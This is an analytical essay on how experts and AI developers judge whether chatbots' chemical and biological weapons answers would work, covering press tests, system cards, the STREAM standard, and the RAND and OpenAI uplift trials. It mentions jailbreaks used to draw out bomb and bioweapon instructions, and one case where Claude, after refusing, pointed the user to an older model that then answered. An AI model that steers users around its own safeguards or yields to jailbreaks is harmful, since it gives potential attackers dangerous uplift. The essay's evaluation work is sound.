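The Alice study was more systematic than the press investigations. According to GNET, its researchers conversed with the models in their default configuration, without technical jailbreaks. Experts with doctorate-level knowledge of chemistry and biology then checked the answers and ranked them for safety, veracity and actionability. They counted an answer as a safeguard failure if they judged it both highly unsafe and "operationally actionable".

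Separating truth from actionability is useful because a false instruction can be easy to follow. But the rule for counting a failure includes only danger and actionability. The experts may have assumed that an actionable answer was accurate, or they may have meant only that it was specific enough to act on. Without the veracity scores, readers can't tell how many of the answers counted as failures were accurate.

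One session ran to 54 pages and, according to GNET, included detailed help with every stage from acquiring dangerous biological materials to deploying them. That length reflects badly on the safeguards, but it also leaves more room for small errors to add up. If each page had one essential step with an independent 99% chance of working, the full set of instructions would work 58% of the time.

The reviewers also worked for Alice, a company that profits from concern about AI safety. In its summary of the study, Alice claims that extremists have always lacked capability, not intent, and that AI is "closing that gap". Alice employed both the people who obtained the answers and the people who checked them. Its experts may have judged every answer correctly, but a second team with no stake in the result should score the same transcripts.

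### The test tubes at the White House

The 2023 White House demonstration used physical materials but was not a practical test. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates it to April of that year. Rocco Casagrande, the former UN weapons inspector, carried a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube that held a dozen test tubes. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the ingredients could have caused the next pandemic "if assembled correctly".

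Published accounts disagree about which chatbot was involved. The New York Times names ChatGPT and calls its instructions accurate. A passage from Bloomberg's story, quoted in *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), says Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. It also says that Casagrande asked Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA, and that Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. Both accounts could be true if the two men used both chatbots, but anyone checking the instructions would first need to know which chatbot wrote them.

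The demonstration tested only whether someone could obtain the ingredients. The buyer was also an MIT professor, and a supplier might question a professor less closely than a stranger.

Bloomberg notes that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work, and none of these accounts reports that anyone attempted it. The demonstration also did not show what a novice could do, since Esvelt and Casagrande had the training to notice if a chatbot named the wrong ingredient. It could not show uplift either, because it had no baseline and either man could probably have chosen a pathogen and found a supplier without AI.

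Chemjobber, a chemistry blogger, wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. He also thought that university libraries were probably a better source for a would-be attacker than a chatbot. He was right that a tube of DNA is a long way from a virus, but the comparison to a steak goes too far, because scientists have made poliovirus starting from synthetic DNA. His point about libraries is a claim about uplift, which the demonstration did not test.

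### How verdicts change in retelling

Other websites brought Taulbee's opinion about the bomb instructions to many readers but worded it differently. NDTV's *Hacker Manipulates ChatGPT Into Revealing Instructions For Making Homemade Bomb* calls him a research scientist who "verified" ChatGPT's output. Apostol calls him a professor and says the instructions were largely accurate. GBHackers' *Hacker Tricks ChatGPT to Get Details for Making Homemade Bombs* says unnamed "experts confirmed" that someone could use the instructions to make something that would detonate.

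Taulbee could have said all of this, so the stronger wording about detonation is not necessarily an exaggeration. The plural in GBHackers is a clearer problem, because readers would think that several people had reached the same conclusion, when the other two accounts name only Taulbee. That can make a finding look much stronger than it is. In the earlier invented example, a second independent approval raised the chance that an answer would work from 43% to 69%.

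*ChatGPT safeguards can be hacked to access bioweapons instructions* (2025), a popular account of NBC News's tests, dropped the caution from Batalis's verdict. NBC reported that individual steps often "appeared to be correct" but that the instructions were "unlikely to work" as a set. The popular account said that the individual steps "were correct" and that the set "wouldn't work". The first change makes the model look more capable than NBC reported, and the second makes it look less dangerous.

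The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database of AI incidents with machine-written summaries, which it says do not represent its official views. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises The New York Times investigation without mentioning the seven reviewers or their doubts. Its explanation of why the case belongs in the database calls the plans "actionable", although the companies had disputed that they were. The summary in a later entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), which covers a Wall Street Journal report, calls the instructions "detailed and accurate" but does not mention who checked them.

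An extract can make a verdict seem stronger by leaving out other parts of the article, even if the wording is unchanged. The MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* is an extract from the New York Times article, posted under the name of its reporter, Dance. It includes Esvelt's examples and the statement that the chatbot gave him accurate instructions in 2023, but omits the outside reviewers and the companies' replies. By contrast, Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* gives the companies' position in the introduction, directly below the headline.

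### Testing the developers' replies

Google said the information in its Gemini chats was already public, but this does not show that the instructions would fail. A chatbot's instructions are more likely to be correct if it copied them accurately from a published method.

"Public" can also mean that each fact is available somewhere, that a person could find all the facts in an afternoon, or that somebody has already published them together as a plan. Batalis told NBC News that chatbots have access to laboratory methods because scientists publish them in detail, and that a Google search would find the same information. Her statement supports the first meaning and perhaps the second. It also fits the ten answers she read, in which the model had gathered plausible steps but had not combined them into a working plan.

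The reply is weaker when the chatbot has usefully analysed public facts. In one of the chats described by The New York Times, Gemini ranked threats to the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. The figures may all be public, but somebody would still have to think of comparing them. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, told NBC that a patient expert who answers every question is more useful than no expert, even though an attack remains very difficult.

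A company could test its claim that the information was already public by giving a second person the same task and an ordinary search engine, then asking a specialist to compare the results without knowing which came from the chatbot. No company described such a test in the replies that NBC News and The New York Times printed. Without one, the claim is another expert opinion from the company's side.

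Companies also commonly reply that the text sounds convincing but would not be enough to act on. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said this about Claude's recipe for a toxin, and all three companies told The New York Times that the chats lacked enough detail for someone to cause harm. This is a claim about feasibility, so an expert could confirm or refute it by checking what is missing. A company has good reason not to publish the missing details, but it could show them in confidence to a reviewer the newspaper trusts.

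The amount of detail in an answer is a poor measure of how much it would help someone. The 8,000-word virus instructions from Google's Deep Research tool were detailed but partly wrong, and a trained biologist might get more from one correct sentence about a problem that had held up the work. Anyone who judges an answer to have "not enough detail" therefore needs to say for which user. The same applies to OpenAI's statement that a ChatGPT conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". That conversation concerned releasing material from the air, and Kuhn thought such logistical advice could help skilled biologists.

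The two replies are also in tension, because text that accurately repeats published science does more than sound plausible. Each reply may fit a different transcript, or different parts of the same one. But a company that gives both replies about the same set of instructions should say which parts are public and which are wrong.

Companies also respond by describing their safeguards. OpenAI told NBC News that requests for help with mass harm break its rules, that it might ban people who repeatedly make them, and that it constantly improves its models. Google told The New York Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. These replies address the complaint that chatbots comply with such requests, but they don't establish whether the original answers would have worked.

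A later refusal does not show that the earlier answer was dangerous. Sanderford said Anthropic accepts some unnecessary refusals on biological questions as a precaution. When the newspaper's staff asked Claude about an agricultural threat, it refused and suggested switching to an older version. Sanderford said the suggestion was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. The older version then described the "optimal conditions" for the microbe to destroy a crop, but the article quotes no expert on whether the description was accurate.

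## Expert testing commissioned by AI developers and how it is reported

A developer can arrange a better check than a newspaper can. The developer can give experts a version of the model that rarely refuses, pay for many hours of their time and record every conversation. The developer also chooses the experts, decides what to do about their findings and controls how much the public sees. Outsiders learn about these tests mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release.

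### What OpenAI published about GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 included a three-page section on weapons. According to Gaulkin, the testers thought a key risk was that GPT-4 could find public but hard-to-locate information and explain it to a non-expert, which would shorten the user's research time. They also found that the model could give useful feedback on a user's own plan for acquiring a weapon.

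Saving time compared with a search engine is a form of uplift, but the testing did not rigorously compare GPT-4 with one, so the conclusion about saving time was an expert opinion. Lauren Kahn, one of the testers, told Gaulkin she had looked for anything that made GPT-4 much more dangerous than Google. She found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming.

A list of testers can also mislead readers about what was tested. Kahn, for example, studies how AI could affect the risk of unintended conflict between countries, and she mostly tested whether GPT-4 could help with disinformation, hacking and corrupting military data. The testers who knew about chemical weapons and nuclear warheads may have examined weapons instructions, but the public does not know what they tried.

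OpenAI published sample prompts and answers about disinformation and hate speech, but few specific examples about weapons. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with this part of the testing, said the goal was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That is a good reason to withhold a transcript, but not to withhold how many experts read each answer, what scale they used or how often they disagreed, because none of this would help anyone build a weapon.

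### From recruitment to a decision

A developer testing whether a model could help beginners needs beginners to use it and specialists to judge what they produce. If the model might help a professional team, specialists have to do both. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that anyone can download, describes a test with beginners. Reflection had an outside provider recruit people with no scientific education and no study beyond undergraduate level. The firm Nemesys Insights wrote the scoring scheme with help from two outside influenza specialists.

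The developer then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer, and a safeguard that stops one tester may not stop an attacker with a good jailbreak. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators test versions trained against harmful answers, versions without that training, or both. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

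Removing safeguards can also make a model less capable. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them. The extra training that stops a model from refusing may damage its other abilities. The released model may therefore be able to do more than a poor result from an unrestricted version suggests.

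The next element is the scenario, including its limits on time and resources. Participants had up to two days in the planning trials that Anthropic described in 2025, while Reflection gave its participants five hours. A deadline makes a test affordable, but a real attacker doesn't have one, and someone who fails in five hours might succeed in a month. The scenario should also specify the user's training and budget. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a small group with about $15,000 and no education beyond an undergraduate science degree.

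Experts who probe a model may improve its answers without realising it. An expert who spots an error and asks the model to fix it will end up with a better plan than a beginner, who would have accepted the error. The Livermore organisers of the 1960s had a similar worry, so they let the young physicists communicate with their judges only in writing. A developer can reduce the problem by recording the tester's corrections, or by having a non-expert hold the conversation and an expert read the result.

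Developers often score the results with a rubric, which lists what a good plan must contain and gives points for each item. This makes plans easier to compare, but a plan with a fatal flaw can still score highly. For example, if a plan has ten essential stages worth ten points each and nine are right, it scores 90 out of 100 but still fails. In its 2025 trials, Anthropic therefore reported the number of critical failures in each plan alongside the score.

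Finally, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. It can apply them before an expert confirms that a plan would work. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give uplift to people with basic scientific training. Under that rule, an expert's uncertainty about whether instructions would work is a reason to add safeguards.

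### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

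The thresholds require different kinds of expertise. For a known weapon, an expert can compare the model's answer with a method that has already worked. A novel weapon has no such method, so the expert has to decide whether the model's ideas and judgement are as good as those of a specialist with rare expertise.

A model can fall short of CB-2 and still be useful to professionals. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It still placed the model below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. Replacing an expert is a higher bar than helping one, since a model might save a weapons team months of work and still leave the team dependent on its best scientist.

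Anthropic has reached the same verdict on four recent models, listed here in order of release:

| Model | Anthropic's explanation for "not CB-2" | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Below the threshold, but much less clearly than earlier models | Expanded set for the public version, Fable 5 |
| Opus 5 | No more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 | Same as Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Cannot functionally replace rare experts | Same as Fable 5 for the public version, Fable 5.1 |
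| Opus 5.5 | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Same as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |

These four findings are not all independent. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 relative to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Comparing a new model with an old one is a reasonable shortcut when the two perform alike, because repeating every expert exercise might add little. But if the experts were wrong about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

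The table also shows that a threshold label doesn't fully determine a model's safeguards. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same label, but Anthropic gave Opus 5 the protections of an older model and Opus 5.5 the expanded set.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous Risk Report. "Not CB-2" may therefore refer to different thresholds in cards from different months.

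### How few experts a verdict can rest on

The Mythos 5.1 card has about two pages of results from Anthropic's human-run chemical and biological tests and about eleven on the automated tests. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the risk determination depends mostly on the human-run tests. In these, experts and non-experts probed the model and found it lacking in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2.

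Three opinions are a very small sample. Even if all three chemical weapons experts had thought the model fell short, and Anthropic had picked them at random from everyone qualified, up to 63% of qualified experts could still hold the opposite view, at 95% confidence. Ten experts who all agreed would lower that limit to 26%, the same figure as for NBC's ten answers. Developers don't pick experts at random, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

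The number of experts matters less if they can give a specific reason for their verdict. If one chemist identifies a mistake that would stop any user, others can check it. But if an expert's verdict is a general impression, such as that the model "lacks strategic judgement", another expert could talk to the same model and form a different impression. The developer then needs either more experts or a fuller account of their reasons.

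A negative verdict also depends on how hard the testers tried to get good work out of the model. The reviewers raised this concern about one of Anthropic's automated tests, which involves designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model could use one million tokens (the small chunks of text it reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. A low score could therefore reflect a small budget rather than a limit of the model. An expert who gives up on a model after one disappointing conversation could underestimate it in the same way.

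The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an outside check. Anthropic says it ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself and that outside evaluators contribute to its decisions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, but the reviewers found no disclosed outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. They suggested that an outside assessor could at least see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. That would show whether the evidence supports the verdict, although the assessor would still depend on the tests Anthropic had chosen to run.

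Recruiting more experts may not be enough if models keep improving quickly. The reviewers warned that exercises requiring many hours of expert judgement could become impractical, and also recommended new automated tests. Those tests would still need experts to write the questions and decide what counts as a dangerous score.

### What "meaningful uplift" leaves undefined

Even a developer that measured uplift exactly would have to decide how much is meaningful. Suppose 1 in 100 beginners could make a certain weapon with internet search alone, and 2 in 100 could with a model. For another weapon, 20 in 100 could succeed without the model and 30 with it. A developer could call the first result more meaningful because the success rate doubled rather than rising by half, or the second because ten more people in 100 succeeded rather than one.

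The rest of the CB-1 wording is also unclear. Someone with "a basic technical background" could be a nurse, a car mechanic or an engineering graduate, and each would get stuck at different points. "Help" could mean making the weapon possible or saving a week of reading. The card's summary mentions only synthesising a known weapon, while the LessWrong reviewers describe the same capability as significant help to "create, obtain, and deploy" one. An expert could reasonably answer yes for synthesis and no for deployment.

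Developers' reports may also state a precaution rather than a conclusion. Anthropic "judged" that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but said that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having them. The difference may only be one of wording, but a company can treat a model as dangerous without having concluded that it is, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Such a decision is not expert confirmation that the model's instructions work.

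The word "limited" has at least two meanings in recent reports. Anthropic called the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 limited for threat actors who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and noted some uncertainty. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for both kinds of weapon, which under its policy means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and does not materially expand the threats compared with similar downloadable models. Reflection's rating describes how much a model adds to what other models already offer, so a model could help a beginner a great deal and still be rated "Limited" if a rival model helped just as much.

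### Judging a model against its rivals

Reflection calls its approach a marginal risk framework. An attacker who can already download an equally useful model gains little from a new one, so withholding it would prevent little harm. In biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other downloadable models. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 models scored above the 31% that Reflection uses as a reference for human experts. Beam came first with 61%, and the runner-up scored 60.7%.

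This approach can miss small increases that add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5% more helpful to an attacker than the best one available, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Yet the tenth model is 63% more helpful than the one the first developer used for comparison. Comparing a model with its rivals is useful for deciding whether to release it, but can't show how dangerous such models have become. A fixed baseline, such as what people could achieve with internet search in a given year, would reveal the total increase.

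Reflection's test with beginners made the same kind of comparison. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival downloadable model, to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a past pandemic virus. The mean score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, and 17 of the 20 scored zero.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The many zeros suggest that most beginners would get nowhere in five hours with either model. But the trial had no group that used only internet search, so it could not measure uplift over that baseline. Reflection says that the study is small and not statistically significant, and that it treats the result as one piece of evidence among several.

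Refusals might explain part of the difference between the groups. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection describes the version of Beam in the trial only as a pre-launch checkpoint, so readers cannot tell whether it refused participants' requests. The effect of refusals is especially important for a downloadable model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on the pathogen test, so a version of Beam without refusals might have helped its group about as much as Kimi K3 did the other.

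Reflection also reports 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming, in which testers recruited through two companies, Handshake and Mercor, tried to make the model misbehave. They covered 13 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, for an average of about 115 hours each. Reflection used the failures they found to train the model further. It doesn't describe the testers' backgrounds or give any expert ratings of the model's answers about weapons, and the hours aren't evidence that anyone checked whether its instructions would work.

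### Applying STREAM to the Beam trial

STREAM sets out what a model report should disclose about a chemical or biological evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with feedback from 23 outside experts. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each, based only on information in the report itself. The score measures reporting, not the quality of the test, so a badly designed evaluation can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

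The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. McCaslin and colleagues say that red-teaming and uplift studies need further criteria, and that some existing criteria may need adapting. But three of the criteria concern human graders, and the same questions arise whenever an expert scores a written plan. The Beam trial is a good case for applying these three.

| What STREAM asks about human graders | What Reflection reports | What is missing |
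|---|---|---|
| Their number, qualifications, affiliation and recruitment | One "subject-matter expert" | The expert's field, employer and recruitment |
| Their instructions, whether they graded blind, and how they settled disagreements | A rubric with 14 weighted pass/fail indicators | Whether the expert knew which model each participant had used |
| How closely they agreed | Only one expert scored the plans | A second expert's scores |

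STREAM requires, at a minimum, specific qualifications, a statement about blinding and a statement about agreement. On a strict reading, the trial meets none of the three. A more generous assessor might give half a point for the description of the rubric. Reflection names the expertise of the two outside specialists who helped write the rubric, but doesn't say whether either of them did the scoring. It says that it hid the models' names from the participants, but not whether it hid them from the grader. A few more sentences could fill these gaps, but measuring agreement would require a second grader.

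Relying on one grader was risky because one plan produced most of the difference between the groups. One participant in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined total. If the grader had given that plan zero, the group's mean would have fallen from 6.6 to 1.0, close to Beam's 0.4. A grader who knew the plan came from a rival's model might have read it differently without meaning to. Only three plans in the trial scored above zero, so a second expert could have checked those and a sample of the others with little extra work.

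Even a perfect score on the rubric would not show that a plan was complete, because Nemesys Insights left out several key indicators to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. The individual indicators made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan succeeded in sequence. A plan that failed at an early stage could therefore still earn most of its points from later stages that nobody following it would reach.

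Reflection says a client can change the weights, depending on whether it cares more about individual stages or about the sequence. The client here was the developer of one of the two models. Reflection doesn't say whether the developer changed the weights, or whether it settled them before seeing the scores. Because so many scores were zero, different weights would probably not have changed the overall conclusion, but they could matter a great deal in a trial where more participants succeed.

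Reflection also hired the company Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system. According to Reflection, Gray Swan tested 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios, but the report's breakdown by subject adds up to 150 in each field. The 50 may be a selection from the 150. Under STREAM's criterion on the number of test items, developers should give both numbers and explain how they chose the smaller set, because an easier selection would change the result. Without that explanation, it is hard to interpret Reflection's finding that fewer than half of the scenarios in these fields were breakable.

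STREAM also has criteria for how a developer reaches its conclusion. They cover what results would have shown the conclusion to be false, whether the developer wrote this down beforehand, and how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. They also call for reporting notable disagreements about what the results mean, which could be especially useful for expert red-teaming. If two out of three specialists think a model falls short of a threshold, the third's reasons may matter more than the majority's verdict. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that simple majority voting among graders can suppress legitimate dissent.

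Some of this information could be hazardous to publish. STREAM allows a developer to leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement for the report. This may take little extra work, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares STREAM with three earlier model reports, says that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations. An institute that states only that it received the graders' records confirms much less than one that states it scored the plans again and reached the same result.

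## Controlled trials in which experts score attack plans

To measure uplift, a trial needs some participants who work without a chatbot, and the Beam trial had none. In the standard design, the organisers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Both groups get the same task and time limit. Specialists then score the plans without knowing which group wrote them (blind scoring). The difference between the groups' average scores is the estimate of uplift.

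Random assignment stops people from choosing their own group. If volunteers could choose, those who picked the chatbot might be better with technology or less confident in their own research, and either difference would distort the comparison.

A comparison also makes an expert's mistakes less damaging. The expert in the earlier invented example approved 90% of the answers that would work and 30% of those that would fail. Suppose 20% of the internet group's plans and 30% of the chatbot group's plans would work. The expert would approve 42% of the internet group's plans and 48% of the chatbot group's. Both figures are much too high, but the expert still ranks the groups correctly. The measured difference is six percentage points instead of ten, so this kind of error makes uplift look smaller than it is.

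That holds only if the expert makes the same mistakes with both groups. A chatbot may make a plan more fluent, which may make it more convincing. If the expert approved 40% of the chatbot group's failing plans instead of 30%, a chatbot that gave no help would seem to add eight points. Blind scoring reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a chatbot's style can impress experts who don't know where it came from.

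The scores are predictions, since nobody in these trials carried out a plan. If experts wrongly believe that a missing skill doesn't matter, they will probably make the same mistake when scoring both groups' plans, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

### The 2023 classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the student exercise that Peppin and colleagues later criticised for lacking a baseline. Three groups of three or four people at MIT spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. None of the participants had graduate-level training in the sciences. Each group then reported what it had found, and the paper is based on those reports.

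The researchers, who included Kevin Esvelt, judged that the chatbots had suggested the viruses and published methods an expert would have chosen, but had missed an important requirement for one virus. No one scored an attack plan. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is impossible to tell which findings came from the chatbots.

Soice and colleagues called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and said that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. Their abstract, which predicted wide access, was less cautious. The exercise is reasonable evidence that chatbots in 2023 would discuss the subject and were often right about it, but it is not evidence of uplift.

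### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial with an internet-only baseline. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two chatbots, which the report doesn't name. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

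Four experts rated the plans' biology and four rated their operations, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two ratings into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan rated 3 on both scores 3.0, while a plan rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2, although both have an average rating of 3. A strong operations rating therefore makes up less for a poor biology rating than it would in an ordinary average.

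The experts scored the plans using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. They first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained that score first, the expert who gave the highest replied, and the others added anything new. Everyone then scored again.

This discussion lets an expert who has noticed a fatal flaw tell the others, but the final scores are therefore not eight independent opinions. The formal process lowered the scores by more than half a point on average. The experts may have missed flaws when they read alone, or the harshest critic may have influenced the rest by speaking first.

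The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 for viability, and the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). A 95% confidence interval calculated from RAND's published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need a sample ten times larger to detect a difference as small as 0.22.

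The trial gives better evidence that all the plans were poor. None reached 7, the lowest score that RAND called satisfactory. The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of the chatbots available in summer 2023. However, one of the two chatbots tested refused so many detailed questions that most of the teams using it complained, and some went back to Google. The result therefore partly reflects safeguards and doesn't show what the same model could have contributed without them.

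The scores of three extra teams depended heavily on who their members were. Two teams had chatbots but knew little about biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging from its chat logs and what its members said, Mouton and colleagues thought the biological part of its plan came mainly from careful reading of academic papers.

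Only four experts scored that plan, without the formal discussion. Subtracting half a point to make its score comparable with the other teams' would leave it at about 4.7, below the best ordinary team's 5.11. The comparison between chatbot and internet had the same weakness, because each scenario had only one internet-only team. One of those four teams used the first page of its plan to dispute its scenario's premise and received the lowest score of the four.

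In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) criticised RAND for announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, when the trial had tested only whether they help people write a plan. He also suggested comparing why plans failed. Two plans can both score 3 even if one has a mistake that a competent person could fix in an afternoon and the other rests on an impossible idea.

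### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which people worked alone. Fifty had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave everyone internet access and gave a random half of each group GPT-4 as well. The participants had up to five hours for five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, and typically finished in about three hours.

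Gryphon Scientific, the contractor, wrote the tasks and a detailed rubric for each. A specialist with a doctorate in virology scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The second expert's confirmation is a weaker check than independent scoring because that expert had already seen the first one's scores.

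Under the accuracy score, a participant who missed an early step in part of a task got no points for more advanced steps in that part. This is more realistic than the Beam trial's rubric, which largely rewarded correct late stages even after a fatal early mistake. But as Walsh pointed out, someone who makes one early mistake and gets everything else right can score about the same as someone who knows nothing. The score then doesn't show that the first person needs only one correction to reach a good answer.

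GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores, which covered practical details, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant. It found no sign that GPT-4 saved time.

The trial can't show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise and how much came from using an unrestricted model. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

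The gains in completeness may also partly reflect writing style. Blind graders can give points only for what is in the written answer, and OpenAI noted that language models write at length, while people who search the internet often don't write down every relevant detail they find.

The trial also couldn't show whether anyone had a plan that would work as a whole. For safety, OpenAI gave each of the five tasks a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into one recipe. Its experts therefore scored five separate answers, while RAND's experts could judge whether the parts of a plan fitted together.

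### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI's claim that the differences weren't significant depended on a statistical correction. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But if they run ten independent tests on a chatbot that makes no difference, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests it drops from 5% to 0.5%.

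OpenAI tested every outcome for each task and each group of participants, then applied the correction. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had made its product look safer than the data showed, though he guessed that this was unintentional. In his view, the statistical correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear prediction, but OpenAI had one obvious question and could have used a single test to find out whether a language model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that people with GPT-4 did better in nine of the ten accuracy comparisons.

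Marcus is right about the main question. The correction would be appropriate for a claim about a particular stage, such as "GPT-4 helps experts with the fourth task", because OpenAI could have picked that task after seeing which result looked best. It makes much less sense for the overall effect, and it makes a real effect easier to miss. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), which researchers conventionally call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, OpenAI's type of test would detect that effect about 87% of the time at the usual threshold, but only about 55% with a correction for ten tests.

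Missing a real effect matters more in these trials than in most research. OpenAI said it wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire" for dangerous models, and acknowledged that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, a larger share of the experts with GPT-4 than of those without it scored at least 8, and he compared this to five coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent, because the same 50 people did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would probably do better on all of them.

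He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. This fourfold difference could be due to chance. If GPT-4 had no effect and five of the 50 experts were going to reach 8 anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

Choosing to test total accuracy after seeing the data isn't ideal either, since OpenAI had also measured completeness, innovation, time and difficulty. Marcus proposed the best solution, which is to repeat the trial with more experts and a single test published beforehand. Even a clearly significant result would not show how much 0.88 points matters, and OpenAI said it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous.

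### Anthropic's trials from Claude Opus 4 onward

In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other group also used a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic says biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group in the Claude Opus 4 trial had eight to ten people, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte did the grading. The institute compared seven AI developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. It presumably left out OpenAI's trial because that trial had tested a much older model.

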